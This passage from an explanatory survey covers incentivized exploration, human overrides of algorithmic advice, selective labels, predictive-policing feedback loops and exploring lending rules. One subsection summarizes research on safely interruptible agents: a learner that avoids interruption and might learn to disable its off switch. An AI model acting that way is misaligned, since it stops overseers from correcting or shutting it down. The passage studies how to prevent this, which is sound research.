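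Their worked example has two options with fixed but unknown rewards. Suppose a main road saves drivers between −1 and 5 minutes compared with their usual route, and a back road between −5 and 5 minutes, with all values in each range equally likely. The main road saves 2 minutes on average and the back road 0, so the first driver takes the main road. If the app says nothing, everyone else does the same. If it publishes all results, the second driver tries the back road only if the main road saved no time. In about 21% of cases, drivers then stay on the main road forever although the back road is faster.

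The app can do better by giving only a recommendation. It sends the second driver to the back road whenever the main road saved at most 1 minute. That driver can then infer that the main road saves between −1 and 1 minutes, or 0 on average, and so has no reason to disobey.

The third driver may get the same recommendation for two reasons: the second driver found that the back road is faster, or the third driver is the first to test it. The driver will obey if

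(chance that the app knows the back road is faster) × (average gain) ≥ (chance that this driver is the tester) × (average loss).

The left side is about 0.42 minutes. The right side reaches the same value at an upper limit of about 2.46, so the app can use the third driver as a tester if the main road saved between 1 and about 2.46 minutes. Kremer and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.23, but that would make the expected loss 0.79 minutes and violate their own condition. By the same calculation, the fourth driver can test if the saving was up to 3.57 minutes, the fifth if it was up to 4.45, and the sixth in all remaining cases. After six drivers, the app has times for both roads, and everyone else gets the faster one. In general, the number of drivers who explore is limited, regardless of how many will follow. If drivers don't know their place in line at all, the app can explore as freely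 as if it controlled the cars, because each driver is far more likely to benefit from the exploration than to do it.

### When outcomes are partly luck

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extended the method to rewards that vary from person to person. Suppose patients believe that drug A cures either 40% or 80% of people, with equal chances, and expect drug B to cure 50%. On average they expect 60% from A, so without advice they would all take A. A program first gives A to enough patients to learn its cure rate. It then divides later patients into groups of L:

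1. If A cures 40%, the program recommends B to everyone.
2. If A cures 80%, it recommends B to one randomly chosen patient in each group and A to the others.

A patient who is told to take B does not know which case applies. The patient will obey if

L ≥ 1 + (A's expected rate − B's expected rate) / (probability that the data favor B × average advantage of B when they do).

The minimum group size here is 1 + 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10) = 3. With groups of three, a patient told to take B can infer a 75% chance that A is the worse drug, and so expects a 50% cure rate from either drug. If patients expected only 42% from B, the groups would need at least 19 people. If they expected less than 40%, no recommendation could persuade them to take B, because no result from A would make B look better.

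When many people take part, this kind of exploration performs almost as well as an ordinary bandit method. Mansour and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows at the same rate, √T for T people up to a logarithmic factor, plus a fixed amount that depends on people's initial beliefs. But this amount can be very large when people strongly doubt an option, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options.

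The adviser could also pay people to explore. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) shows that after a fixed amount of initial exploration, people have good reason to follow Thompson sampling's recommendations. This implies that a fixed total payment would be enough, however many people come later. Mansour and colleagues point out that payments may attract mostly poorer patients, which would distort the results, and that money does not fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

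### When people know more than the adviser thinks

These methods depend on the adviser knowing what people know. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, study people who may have other sources of information, such as a traffic report on the radio. In one example, option 1 gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and option 2 either always gives 1, with 40% probability, or always gives 0. Half the people privately see all past results, and the adviser cannot tell who they are.

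If option 1 gives 0.7, an informed person will refuse option 2, which is worth only 0.4 on average. An adviser who gives only advice that everyone would follow can therefore never test option 2, and regret grows in proportion to T. The solution is to accept some refusals and repeat the exploratory recommendation until an uninformed person follows it, which takes two attempts on average. But if everyone sees the past results, no message can persuade anyone to try option 2. This is a serious limit in a court, where the same judges hear many cases and learn how some of them turned out.

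Chakarov and colleagues also drop the assumption that people follow the advice when two options look equally good. Suppose one option always gives 0.5 and the other gives a fixed but unknown reward between 0 and 1. If the first person picks the known option, the adviser sends the second person a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the first person tries the unknown option and does well, the adviser also sends a number in that range. The second person knows this rule, so after receiving such a number they expect the unknown option to be at least as good as the known one, and possibly better. Nobody is deceived in the theory, but a hospital could hardly send patients invented results.

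Their other results are less encouraging. If people ignore small improvements, for instance by staying on a familiar route to avoid the trouble of switching, then in some cases regret grows in proportion to T whatever the adviser does. The same can happen if people start with different beliefs and may pick any option that is reasonable under some of them.

Hospitals that test treatments over many years also collect their own results, so an adviser cannot keep them uninformed. Each would prefer to let the others experiment. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) uses access to shared results as the reward for taking part. In each round of its method, every hospital first reveals which treatment it used. Those that followed the joint plan then exchange results, and the group permanently excludes any hospital that did not. If the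 hospitals exchanged results first, one could use the treatment it thought best, collect the others' results and leave.

No hospital can gain by breaking these rules if the others keep them. With m hospitals, each one's regret can be as low as order √(KT/m), so each of ten hospitals can have about a third of the regret it would have working alone. Hospitals must be able to verify one another's treatments and results, which is easier with signed computer records than with patients' reports of how they feel.

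### Trust, disclosure and commitment

Mansour and colleagues assume that the adviser commits to a policy and that people trust it to keep to that policy. People must also calculate correctly what a recommendation implies, or rely on someone who has checked. None of these papers tested whether real people would keep following an adviser they knew was experimenting on some of them.

One objection is that the adviser gives some people advice that is bad by its own estimates. In the drug example, if A cures 80% of patients, the program sends one patient in three to a drug with an estimated cure rate of 50%. Mansour and colleagues reply that the scheme is fair because patients can always ignore the advice and choose by their own beliefs, so nobody's expected result gets worse. That is true compared with having no data, but a patient who could see the program's data would take A.

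They also argue that medicine already accepts this kind of secrecy. As they understand the rules, researchers must tell patients about a trial but need not reveal its results while it is running, and leaks could bias patients and doctors. The comparison is fair for a trial that patients have agreed to join, but weaker for a navigation app whose users think that every route is meant to be the fastest for them.

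Another answer is to show people some of the real data, so that they don't have to trust an unexplained recommendation. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018), each person sees the complete results of some earlier people. The adviser chooses these people by their place in line, regardless of their results, and includes everything they saw. The data are unbiased, so people can take them at face value without working out the adviser's strategy. Separating people into groups also protects against bad luck. If each of three groups has a 12% chance of wrongly giving up on an option, as in the lender's example, the chance that all three do so is about 0.2%.

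Commitment is harder to secure when the adviser has interests of its own. Mansour and colleagues show that their method also works for an adviser whose goals differ from those of the people it advises, such as a shop that prefers to sell expensive products. The shop can steer customers toward those products as long as its advice is still worth following on average. A customer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell this steering from exploration that benefits later customers. An outside auditor could, but only with access to the shop's policy and its records of past results.

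## What an algorithm can learn when people overrule it

Incentivized exploration works only if people have good reason to follow the algorithm's advice. When they overrule it, what the algorithm can learn depends on what it logs and how it assigns credit for the outcome.

### Three entries in the log

Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing a loan, and the officer refuses it. The officer may have planned to refuse anyway, or may have planned to approve until the recommendation appeared. The bank can tell these cases apart only if it logs the recommendation, the action the officer first intended, and the action taken, but the intended action is usually missing.

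A learner can go wrong even with the other two entries. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, study an algorithm that recommends an action and then sees both what the person did and the reward. In one of their examples, a treatment lowers every patient's chance of a good outcome by 25 percentage points. Half the patients are rich and always take it, which lowers their chance from 100% to 75%. The other half are poor and take it only if an app recommends it, which lowers their chance from 50% to 25%. The app does not know who is rich. If it recommends the treatment to a random half of patients, it will calculate these success rates:

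| How the app credits outcomes | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| To the recommendation | 50% | 62.5% |
| To the action taken | 58% | 50% |
| To the action taken, but only if the app recommended it | 50% | 50% |
| True rates if all patients did the same | 50% | 75% |

If the app credits each outcome to its recommendation, it ranks the two options correctly but finds only half the true difference between them, because half the patients ignore the app. The usual regret bounds still hold, since the app is choosing between two recommendations and observing the outcomes.

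Crediting each outcome to the action the patient took makes the harmful treatment look better than no treatment. This method treats patients' choices as random, but all the untreated patients are poor and less healthy to begin with. The app would keep recommending the treatment and lose 12.5 good outcomes per hundred patients, however long it ran. Counting only the cases where patients followed the advice produces a tie between the two options, because the rich patients still appear only among the treated.

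When people's reasons for ignoring advice have nothing to do with their prospects, crediting the action taken works better because it removes the dilution. An app's designers cannot know in advance whether this is the case, so Della Penna and colleagues propose a hybrid. It draws two options by Thompson sampling, using outcomes credited to recommendations. If the draws agree, it stays with Thompson sampling. If they differ, the evidence is still unclear, and the hybrid uses another algorithm that also learns from the actions taken.

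In simulated trials of 10,000 patients, based on a large stroke trial, this hybrid saved 8.9 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for Thompson sampling alone. The gain is small. It is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap and the researchers had to assume that patients who did not comply took the opposite treatment.

### Random recommendations as an instrument

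The app in the example can recover the true effect of the treatment. Recommending the treatment instead of no treatment raises the share of patients who take it from 50% to 100%, and lowers the success rate by 12.5 points. Only half the patients changed their behavior, so the effect on them must be −12.5 / 0.5 = −25 points. In general,

effect of the action = (change in average outcome) / (change in the share of people who take the action),

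where both changes come from switching the recommendation. Economists call a recommendation used in this way an instrument. With two possible actions, the calculation requires four assumptions:

1. The algorithm picks the recommendation at random.
2. The recommendation affects the outcome only through the recorded action.
3. Switching the recommendation changes some people's actions.
4. Nobody does the opposite of whatever the algorithm recommends.

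The result applies only to people who would follow either recommendation. In *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, Kallus (2017) extends the method to more actions and to everyone's average outcome by replacing the fourth assumption with homogeneity. Homogeneity means that the average gain from one action over another is the same however people respond to recommendations. The average outcome after each recommendation is then the sum of the actions' average outcomes, each weighted by the share of people who take that action.

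For the app, this gives two equations. When the app recommends treatment, everyone takes it, so treatment has a success rate of 50%. When the app recommends no treatment, half take the treatment anyway, so the 62.5% success rate in that group is the average of 50% and the rate without treatment, which must be 75%. Both match the true rates. Kallus proves that algorithms using such equations can keep the regret for people who follow advice to the order of log T. The proof requires setting the amount of exploration using quantities the algorithm does not know at the start. A version that estimates these quantities as it runs did well in a simulation but has no guarantee.

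Homogeneity is a strong assumption when experts overrule the advice, because it tends to fail when their overrides are wise. For example, if a judge rejects cash bail for arrestees who would return to court anyway, cash bail does less for those arrestees than for the others.

Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, gives an extreme example. Two kinds of patients are equally common, each needs a different treatment, and only the doctor can tell them apart. A program that assigned everyone the same treatment would be right half the time, while one that recommended "use your own judgment" would always be right. The program could learn that this is the best recommendation without learning which treatment suits which patients. That is enough for a hospital that will keep its doctors in charge, but a regulator writing a treatment guideline needs to know what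 the treatments do.

These two goals can conflict even without expert judgment. In an example by Kallus, five-eighths of patients follow any advice, and treatment 1 is best for them, with a reward of 1. The others also take treatment 1 when it is recommended, but their reward is −4. Recommending treatment 3 is better on average, because those who follow the advice get 0, and the others take treatment 2 instead and also get 0. An algorithm that finds the best recommendation therefore gives most patients the wrong treatment. Kallus proves that in such cases, under any algorithm, at least one of the two kinds of regret grows in proportion to T. The conflict disappears when there are only two treatments and nobody does the opposite of what is recommended, because the recommendation then affects only the people who follow it.

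The method also needs a lot of data when recommendations rarely change what people do. If the recommendation changes the action in a share p of cases, the learner needs about 1/p² times as many cases as it would with full compliance. If only a tenth of people respond, telling a 70% success rate from a 75% one takes about 125,000 cases per option instead of 1,250. Della Penna proposes an algorithm that reports only a very wide range for a treatment's effect until the data show clearly that recommendations are changing actions.

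This doesn't require anyone to state an intention, so honesty isn't a problem. But a court could hardly recommend cash bail at random. It could instead randomize whether the judge sees a score, as the Dane County trial did, and use that as the instrument. The second assumption might then fail, because a judge who sees a high score may add supervision to a signature bond, and the difference wouldn't appear in a log that records only "signature bond". Similarly, a loan officer who overrules a refusal may approve the loan on stricter terms. A bank can randomize recommendations more easily, at least for applicants so close to its cutoff that it hardly matters which way the decision goes.

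Courts and banks record what they decided, but an app often cannot detect whether a patient took the pill. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) handles this case by treating the action taken as unobserved and estimating it along with the rewards.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

An instrument makes no use of the intended action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show what a learner can gain from it. A casino has two slot machines, and it has noticed that customers choose between them according to whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The customers are unaware of this habit. The casino sets the chances of winning as follows, with the customer's usual choice marked:

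| | Sober, no lights | Sober, lights | Drunk, no lights | Drunk, lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (usual choice) | 50% | 40% | 20% (usual choice) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (usual choice) | 20% (usual choice) | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Customers who play as they like win 15% of the time, the average of the four marked cells. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, which inspectors test by paying customers to play a machine picked at random. Each machine then pays out exactly 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

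Like the inspectors, a standard bandit algorithm that picks machines for the customers would find that both machines pay 30%, so there is nothing for it to learn. But if each customer played the machine they did *not* intend to play, they would win 45% of the time, the average of the four unmarked cells. A customer who intends to play machine 1 is either sober with no lights or drunk with lights, and machine 2 is better in both cases.

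The remedy is to compare the machines separately for each machine the customer intended to play. In simulations with 1,000 plays, standard Thompson sampling had a regret of about 150, while a version that used the customer's intention had a regret of 11. A third version also started with data on how customers fared when they chose for themselves, and had a regret of about 1.

The customers make the worst possible choices, which is why their intentions are so useful. A person's intended action is informative whenever the person is responding to something that also affects the outcome, even if they respond badly. If customers picked machines by tossing a coin, they would win twice as often, but their intentions would be useless to the algorithm.

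The 45% can also be calculated without asking anyone about their intentions. If all customers played machine 1, they would win 30% of the time. The half who intended to play it anyway win 15% of the time, so the other half must win 45% of the time, because (15% + 45%) / 2 = 30%. This calculation needs only a randomized experiment and a record of what people do when left alone. It works when there are two options and both sets of data come from the same population.

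Della Penna and colleagues object that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient or a doctor, so there may be no way to find out how the opposite choice would have turned out. The objection is weaker when experts disagree and an ordinary randomized trial would be acceptable.

### Rules that use the person's intention

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022), in *Optimal Regimes for Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, turn this idea into a general rule for decisions with two options. For each kind of case that the record can distinguish, they ask which action would be better if the person intended yes, and which would be better if they intended no. There are three possible instructions:

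- If the same action is better either way, take that action.
- If the intended action is better either way, do what the person intended.
- If the other action is better either way, do the opposite, as in the casino.

If the estimates are correct, this rule does at least as well on average as the person alone and as the best algorithm that uses only the record. This is because the rule could always obey the person or always ignore them, so it departs from these policies only where that helps. An algorithm based on an ordinary randomized trial is not guaranteed to do as well as a human expert, because the trial does not capture what the expert can see.

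The third instruction is best treated as a sign that something has gone wrong. Stensrud and colleagues mention Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician who noticed that women died of fever more often when doctors, expecting complications, sent them to elite hospital wards. Sending them elsewhere would have helped, but the underlying problem was that physicians came to the wards from autopsies without washing their hands.

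They also applied the method to 13,011 patients assessed for intensive care in UK hospitals. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 86% survived for seven days. Estimated survival was 93% under the best rule based on age, sex and a severity score, and 97% under the best rule that also used the doctor's decision. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 77% to 100%, so the data do not show that the rule would beat the doctors. The estimates are this uncertain partly because admissions were not randomized, so the researchers had to use the number of occupied beds as an instrumental variable.

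A trial could give firmer evidence. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking each doctor whether they would admit the patient, recording the answer, and then randomly assigning the patient to admission, no admission or the doctor's preference. This design also encourages doctors who care about their patients to answer honestly, because the answer either determines whether the patient is admitted or has no effect.

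Once a rule is in regular use, people may have a reason to misstate their intentions. If a court adopted a rule that reversed the judge's intention in some kinds of case, a judge who wanted cash bail in such a case would soon learn to say "signature bond". Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that people may change their intended decisions when they know an algorithm will use them, and that the guarantee then no longer holds.

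They suggest that the program avoid asking what the judge intends by displaying its advice for both possible intentions, for example "if you were going to require cash bail, reconsider; otherwise go ahead". The judge compares this with their own view without telling anyone what that view was. This suits a court, where lawyers might demand to see a judge's first opinion and the judge might feel bound by it. But the judge can still ignore the advice, so decisions may not improve.

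A bank could record officers' intentions more easily if its software hid the program's score until the officer entered a provisional decision. Officers may enter this decision carelessly if they know they can revise it. If the bank also judges them by how often they agree with the program, they will try to guess the score. The bank could give officers a reason to take the provisional decision seriously by carrying it out in a small random share of cases.

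### Following the person first

People find it harder to state their intentions when the same patient or borrower needs a series of decisions. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) write in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that people have little reason to state or even think about what they would do once an algorithm is making the decisions, and that their answers may become unreliable after the algorithm has contradicted them several times.

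Their solution is to let the person decide at first and switch to the algorithm once, at a time that depends on how the case develops. Until the switch, the person reveals their intentions through real decisions with real consequences, which the algorithm can later use as evidence about what the person saw. With correct estimates, the best rule of this kind does at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone, because the options include never switching and switching at the start.

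Something similar happened in a 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs that Laurendeau and colleagues describe. A computer was supposed to set the doses for one group, but doctors set them for 79% of that group during the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for the doctors to trust it. The computer group came closer to the target for blood clotting than the group dosed by doctors alone. The trial did not compare different times for switching to the computer, so it can't show that the delay helped.

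Laurendeau and colleagues prove that an ordinary trial combined with records of unaided decisions is not enough to find the best time to switch without further assumptions. To find it, researchers can instead leave patients in their doctors' care and move a random selection into a randomized trial at each stage. With two treatments and two stages, this takes seven groups instead of the usual four.

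A bank could use this approach for struggling borrowers, with an officer handling the first months and a program setting the repayment plan after that. It is less useful at a bail hearing, where there is only one decision and so no earlier one to learn from.

### Interruptions and the lessons a learner draws from them

In a series of decisions, an override can also affect what an algorithm learns about its earlier actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside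 is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out. A robot might also learn to disable its off switch, because being shut down reduces its reward.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard rules estimate the value of an action as follows, where d is the discount factor:

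- Q-learning: reward + d × (estimated value of the *best* next action)
- Sarsa: reward + d × (estimated value of the next action *actually taken*)

If a person forces a bad next action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the previous action's value, while Q-learning does not. In one example, a program can always get a reward of 0.9 per step, or it can get 1 per step in a place where people may force it to make a move worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two options are worth 1.8 and 2 in total if nobody interferes. If people interrupt at least half the time, the second option is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa chooses 0.9 per step and avoids the place where people interrupt. Q-learning still learns that the second option is worth 2.

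A small change makes Sarsa safe too. When a person interrupts, the program updates its estimate with the action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one the person forced on it. This also requires a record of an intended action, but here the program selects that action, so software can log it without relying on anyone to report it honestly. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the data is not a reliable alternative, because it is likely to introduce its own bias.

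The proofs assume that there are a finite number of situations, that the program can reach all of them, and that it keeps trying every action. People therefore cannot interrupt every time, although they can come close. One permitted schedule lets them interrupt with probability up to 1 − 1/log t at step t, which is about 91% at step 100,000. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to methods that search directly for a good policy without estimating the value of each action.

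The theory also assumes that people interrupt based on information available to the program, which is a more serious limit for courts and banks. Q-learning credits each reward to the action taken, as the app for stroke patients did in the second row of the table. If a judge overrules a program because of evidence not in the file, the program can make the same mistake as the app.

Ignoring overrides is also not always right. The warehouse robot should ignore them because rain and rescues are not part of the job its designers had in mind, but a program that advises a judge should learn from them. If it learned as though every recommendation would take effect, it could keep recommending signature bonds that the judge always refuses, when a warning about a missed court date might have changed the judge's mind.

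## Outcomes seen only after one decision, and deliberate exploration as a remedy

Even a complete log of recommendations, intentions and actions does not show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a machine-learning model learns to predict. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees a reward whichever option it chooses, but here a refusal produces no outcome.

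### How a judge's knowledge distorts the data

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half have relatives who will try to make sure they come to court, and 90% of this half would return if released. Of the other half, 50% would return, so the true return rate for the whole group is 70%. The judge learns about the relatives at the hearing, and releases 450 defendants from the first half and 50 from the second. Of these 500, 430 return, or 86%.

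A program trained on the released defendants therefore predicts an 86% chance of return for anyone with this file. If the court followed the program and released everyone with this file, 30% would miss their court date instead of the predicted 14%. The judge's skill causes the error, since a judge who released people by tossing a coin would leave data showing the true return rate of 70%. Collecting ten times as many cases from the skilled judge would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 86%.

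Li and colleagues describe two common shortcuts in hiring software that would also fail here. One counts everyone who was turned down as a failure, which would give a return rate of 43%. The other trains the program to predict the human's decision, so it would learn that judges release half the people with this file, but not which half or whether the judges were right.

Selective labels also distort tests of a finished program. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that measurements based on observed outcomes may overstate a program's accuracy, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. This matters for rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy.

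An evaluator can assume that, among people with the same record, the decision was unrelated to how they would have behaved. Reweighting the observed cases then gives the right answer, but in the example this assumption is false. Alternatively, the evaluator can assume nothing about the missing outcomes. All or none of the 500 detained defendants might have returned if released, so the true return rate could be anywhere from 43% to 93%.

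Even such a wide range can be enough to answer some questions. Liu, Molinari and Velez measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how equally two groups receive each decision. They give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes could make the current algorithm one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness. If none could, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

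### Patrols that find crime where they look

When a program's decisions determine its next batch of data, an error can feed on itself. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and their proportions represent the program's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day has three steps:

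1. The program draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area of that color.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same color.

The force wants to patrol each area in proportion to its share of crime. If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols, but the urn does not settle at an even split. Its final proportions depend only on the starting balls and chance. If it starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

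If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Area A should get about 48% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets none.

Because the rates are so close, a rough calculation suggests that area B would get 90% of the patrols only after tens of billions of discoveries, if chance favors neither area early on. For areas with similar crime rates, the more practical danger is therefore that early luck or a skewed record determines how patrols are split.

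The drift is faster when the rates are further apart or when the program discards old data. PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols, gives recent incidents more weight. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and simulated two areas of Oakland, California, over 1,000 days. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation converged on sending every patrol there. The starting records can also be badly skewed. Another Oakland area had almost two-thirds as much estimated drug use as the busiest one, but only 7 recorded incidents compared with 609.

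Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the feedback but do not remove it. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives Oakland's busier area about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate.

### Correcting the patrol data

The urn goes wrong because it counts discoveries without adjusting for how often the officer patrolled each area. To correct this, the program draws a second ball after each discovery and records the crime only if the two colors differ. An area that gets 90% of the patrols then has only 10% of its discoveries recorded. The table shows the effect when area A gets nine patrols out of ten.

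| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a patrol | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a discovery on each patrol | 10% | 11% |
| Days with a recorded crime, uncorrected | 9% | 1.1% |
| Chance of keeping the record | 10% | 90% |
| Days with a recorded crime, corrected | 0.9% | 0.99% |

The uncorrected record makes area A look eight times as bad as area B, and the correction restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. The correction is a form of importance weighting, since discarding nine records out of ten has the same effect, on average, as giving each one a tenth of the weight. The police can apply it to the data they feed into a commercial program without changing the program. In simulations with PredPol, the corrected predictions fluctuated noisily around the right values.

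Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search more people per patrol in area A than elsewhere, the corrected data will still exaggerate its crime. The correction also needs the true probability that each area is patrolled. If officers sometimes ignore the program and go where they have heard of trouble, the program's probabilities are wrong. If an area's share of patrols falls to zero, there are no discoveries there to reweight.

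### A cut-off that retraining does not move

A lender with a fixed cut-off gives applicants below it no chance of a loan from the start. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates how this can affect later decisions at a new bank. The bank sees applicants' FICO scores, a standard US measure of creditworthiness, but has no repayment records. It profits if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank chooses a cautious cut-off, collects repayment data, fits a standard statistical model and then lends to everyone whose predicted repayment rate is above 70%.

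If the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was practically useless, even though the bank had drawn on 10,000 applicants. With lower initial cut-offs, the bank ended up close to the best possible rule. The high cut-offs failed because the model assumed a particular curve relating scores to repayment, and a curve that fitted the safest borrowers predicted poorly for the rest. More data on safe borrowers could not fix that. Unlike the failure in the earlier example, where a lender wrongly gives up on a group, this one does not depend on bad luck in a small sample.

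Regular retraining may not help either. Suppose a bank lends only to people with scores above 700, and they all repay, as its model predicted. A learning method that changes the model only when it makes mistakes on its training data will leave the cut-off at 700, even if lending to people with scores of 620 would be profitable.

Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if it accepts nobody whom the previous rule would have rejected. Suppose the bank starts with a rule that is too strict, and each update is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δ. After T updates, the probability that the bank still has the wrong rule is at least about 1 − Tδ. If δ is 0.1% and the bank updates its model every month, there is at least an 88% chance that it still has the wrong rule after ten years.

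The theorem does not cover every bank. Many models predict a repayment rate for every score, including scores the bank has never accepted, so retraining can lower the cut-off. The shape of the model determines whether the new cut-off is the right one. Kilbertus and colleagues tested this with two artificial populations. In one, repayment rose steadily with the score, but retraining still settled on the wrong cut-off. In the other, two separate ranges of scores were profitable, and retraining missed one of them.

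### Rules that leave everyone some chance

The proposed remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The data then cover every kind of applicant, so the bank can use importance weighting to get as close as it likes to the best rule.

The bank can limit random lending to applicants it would otherwise refuse. One version accepts everyone above the model's cut-off, and accepts the others with a probability that falls as their score falls. The chance of acceptance is 50% just below the cut-off, about 12% two units lower on the model's internal scale, and 2% four units lower. A fixed schedule, such as accepting every hundredth applicant the bank would otherwise refuse, would also work.

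Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring rules with retrained cut-offs on records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The cut-offs did slightly better at first. By about the hundredth of 200 rounds, the exploring rules had the higher total reward, even after counting their losses from exploring. The exploring rules also treated white and other defendants more equally. But the records cover only people whose later arrest records were known, and the researchers treated these people as the whole population, so the experiment doesn't account for any selection before the data were collected.

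The method also assumes that the file contains everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. The random choice therefore has to determine the actual decision, not just a recommendation that a loan officer can refuse.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long a lender should explore when all applicants look the same. If later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones, the lender should accept everyone until the observed success rate falls below a limit, and then stop lending to the group for good. The limit starts low and rises toward the break-even rate as outcomes accumulate. It starts low because each new loan reveals more when the lender has seen few outcomes.

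This policy involves no random choices, so randomness is not essential to exploration. Randomness adds a known probability for each case, which lets the lender correct its data. The best policy can also stop by mistake, since at some point the expected cost of checking again exceeds the expected gain. Wei proves that a lender that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future should never stop completely, because any finite cost of learning is then negligible.

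### When applicants respond to the model

So far we have assumed that the population stays the same while the lender learns about it. But applicants may pay off a credit card because they know it improves their chances of approval, and a loan itself can improve or ruin someone's finances. Each new model then produces a somewhat different population, an effect known as performative prediction. If the lender sees every outcome and people do not respond too strongly to changes in the model, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, meaning one that is best for the population it produces.

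Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that this can fail when the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% have a low value on some indicator, and the model starts by accepting only those with a high value. All of these borrowers repay, so the model learns to associate a high value with repayment. Because of its simple form, it must then predict that applicants with a low value will default. Each round of retraining confirms this prediction, although it is wrong for 90% of applicants. The model is unusually rigid, and applicants don't respond to its decisions, so the failure comes entirely from the missing labels.

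Their remedy uses the applications of rejected people, which the lender still has. It assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and that the chance differs by at most L per unit of difference between two applicants. Suppose L is 0.15 and the nearest accepted applicants repay 70% of the time. A rejected applicant half a unit away then has a chance between 62.5% and 77.5%, and someone two units away has a chance between 40% and 100%. The lender trains its model on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and on roughly the worst outcomes these ranges allow for rejected ones. The ranges narrow as successive models accept different people.

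Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the resulting models stay within a limited distance of the stable one, but they don't prove that the models stop changing. They tested the method in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, where each applicant's score rose or fell in response to the model. The method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible, and it came closer to the stable model than four alternatives that used only the available outcomes. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was 16% to 24%.

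The method's weak point is that the lender needs to know L. In the main tests the lender already knew it, but a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot work it out from accepted applicants alone, because repayment may change much faster below the cut-off than above it. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated L from a small set of applicants accepted at random. The method therefore reduces the need for exploration but does not remove it. If the relation between applications and repayment also changes with the model, old results go out of date and the lender has to keep exploring.

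### Interviews chosen to learn

The résumé screener that Li and colleagues built explores by adding a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired. The bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the data collected so far. The researchers trained this model and a conventional one on applications from 2016 and 2017, then let each choose as many people as the firm's recruiters had interviewed from January 2018 to April 2019.

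| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of all applicants. The two models differ sharply in whom they select, but both appear to find far more people the firm would hire than its recruiters did. The difference between 32% and 27% might arise because the exploring model sometimes picks weaker candidates to learn about them, or it could be chance. Over time, the two models' yields were not statistically distinguishable, and by the end of the period they were almost the same.

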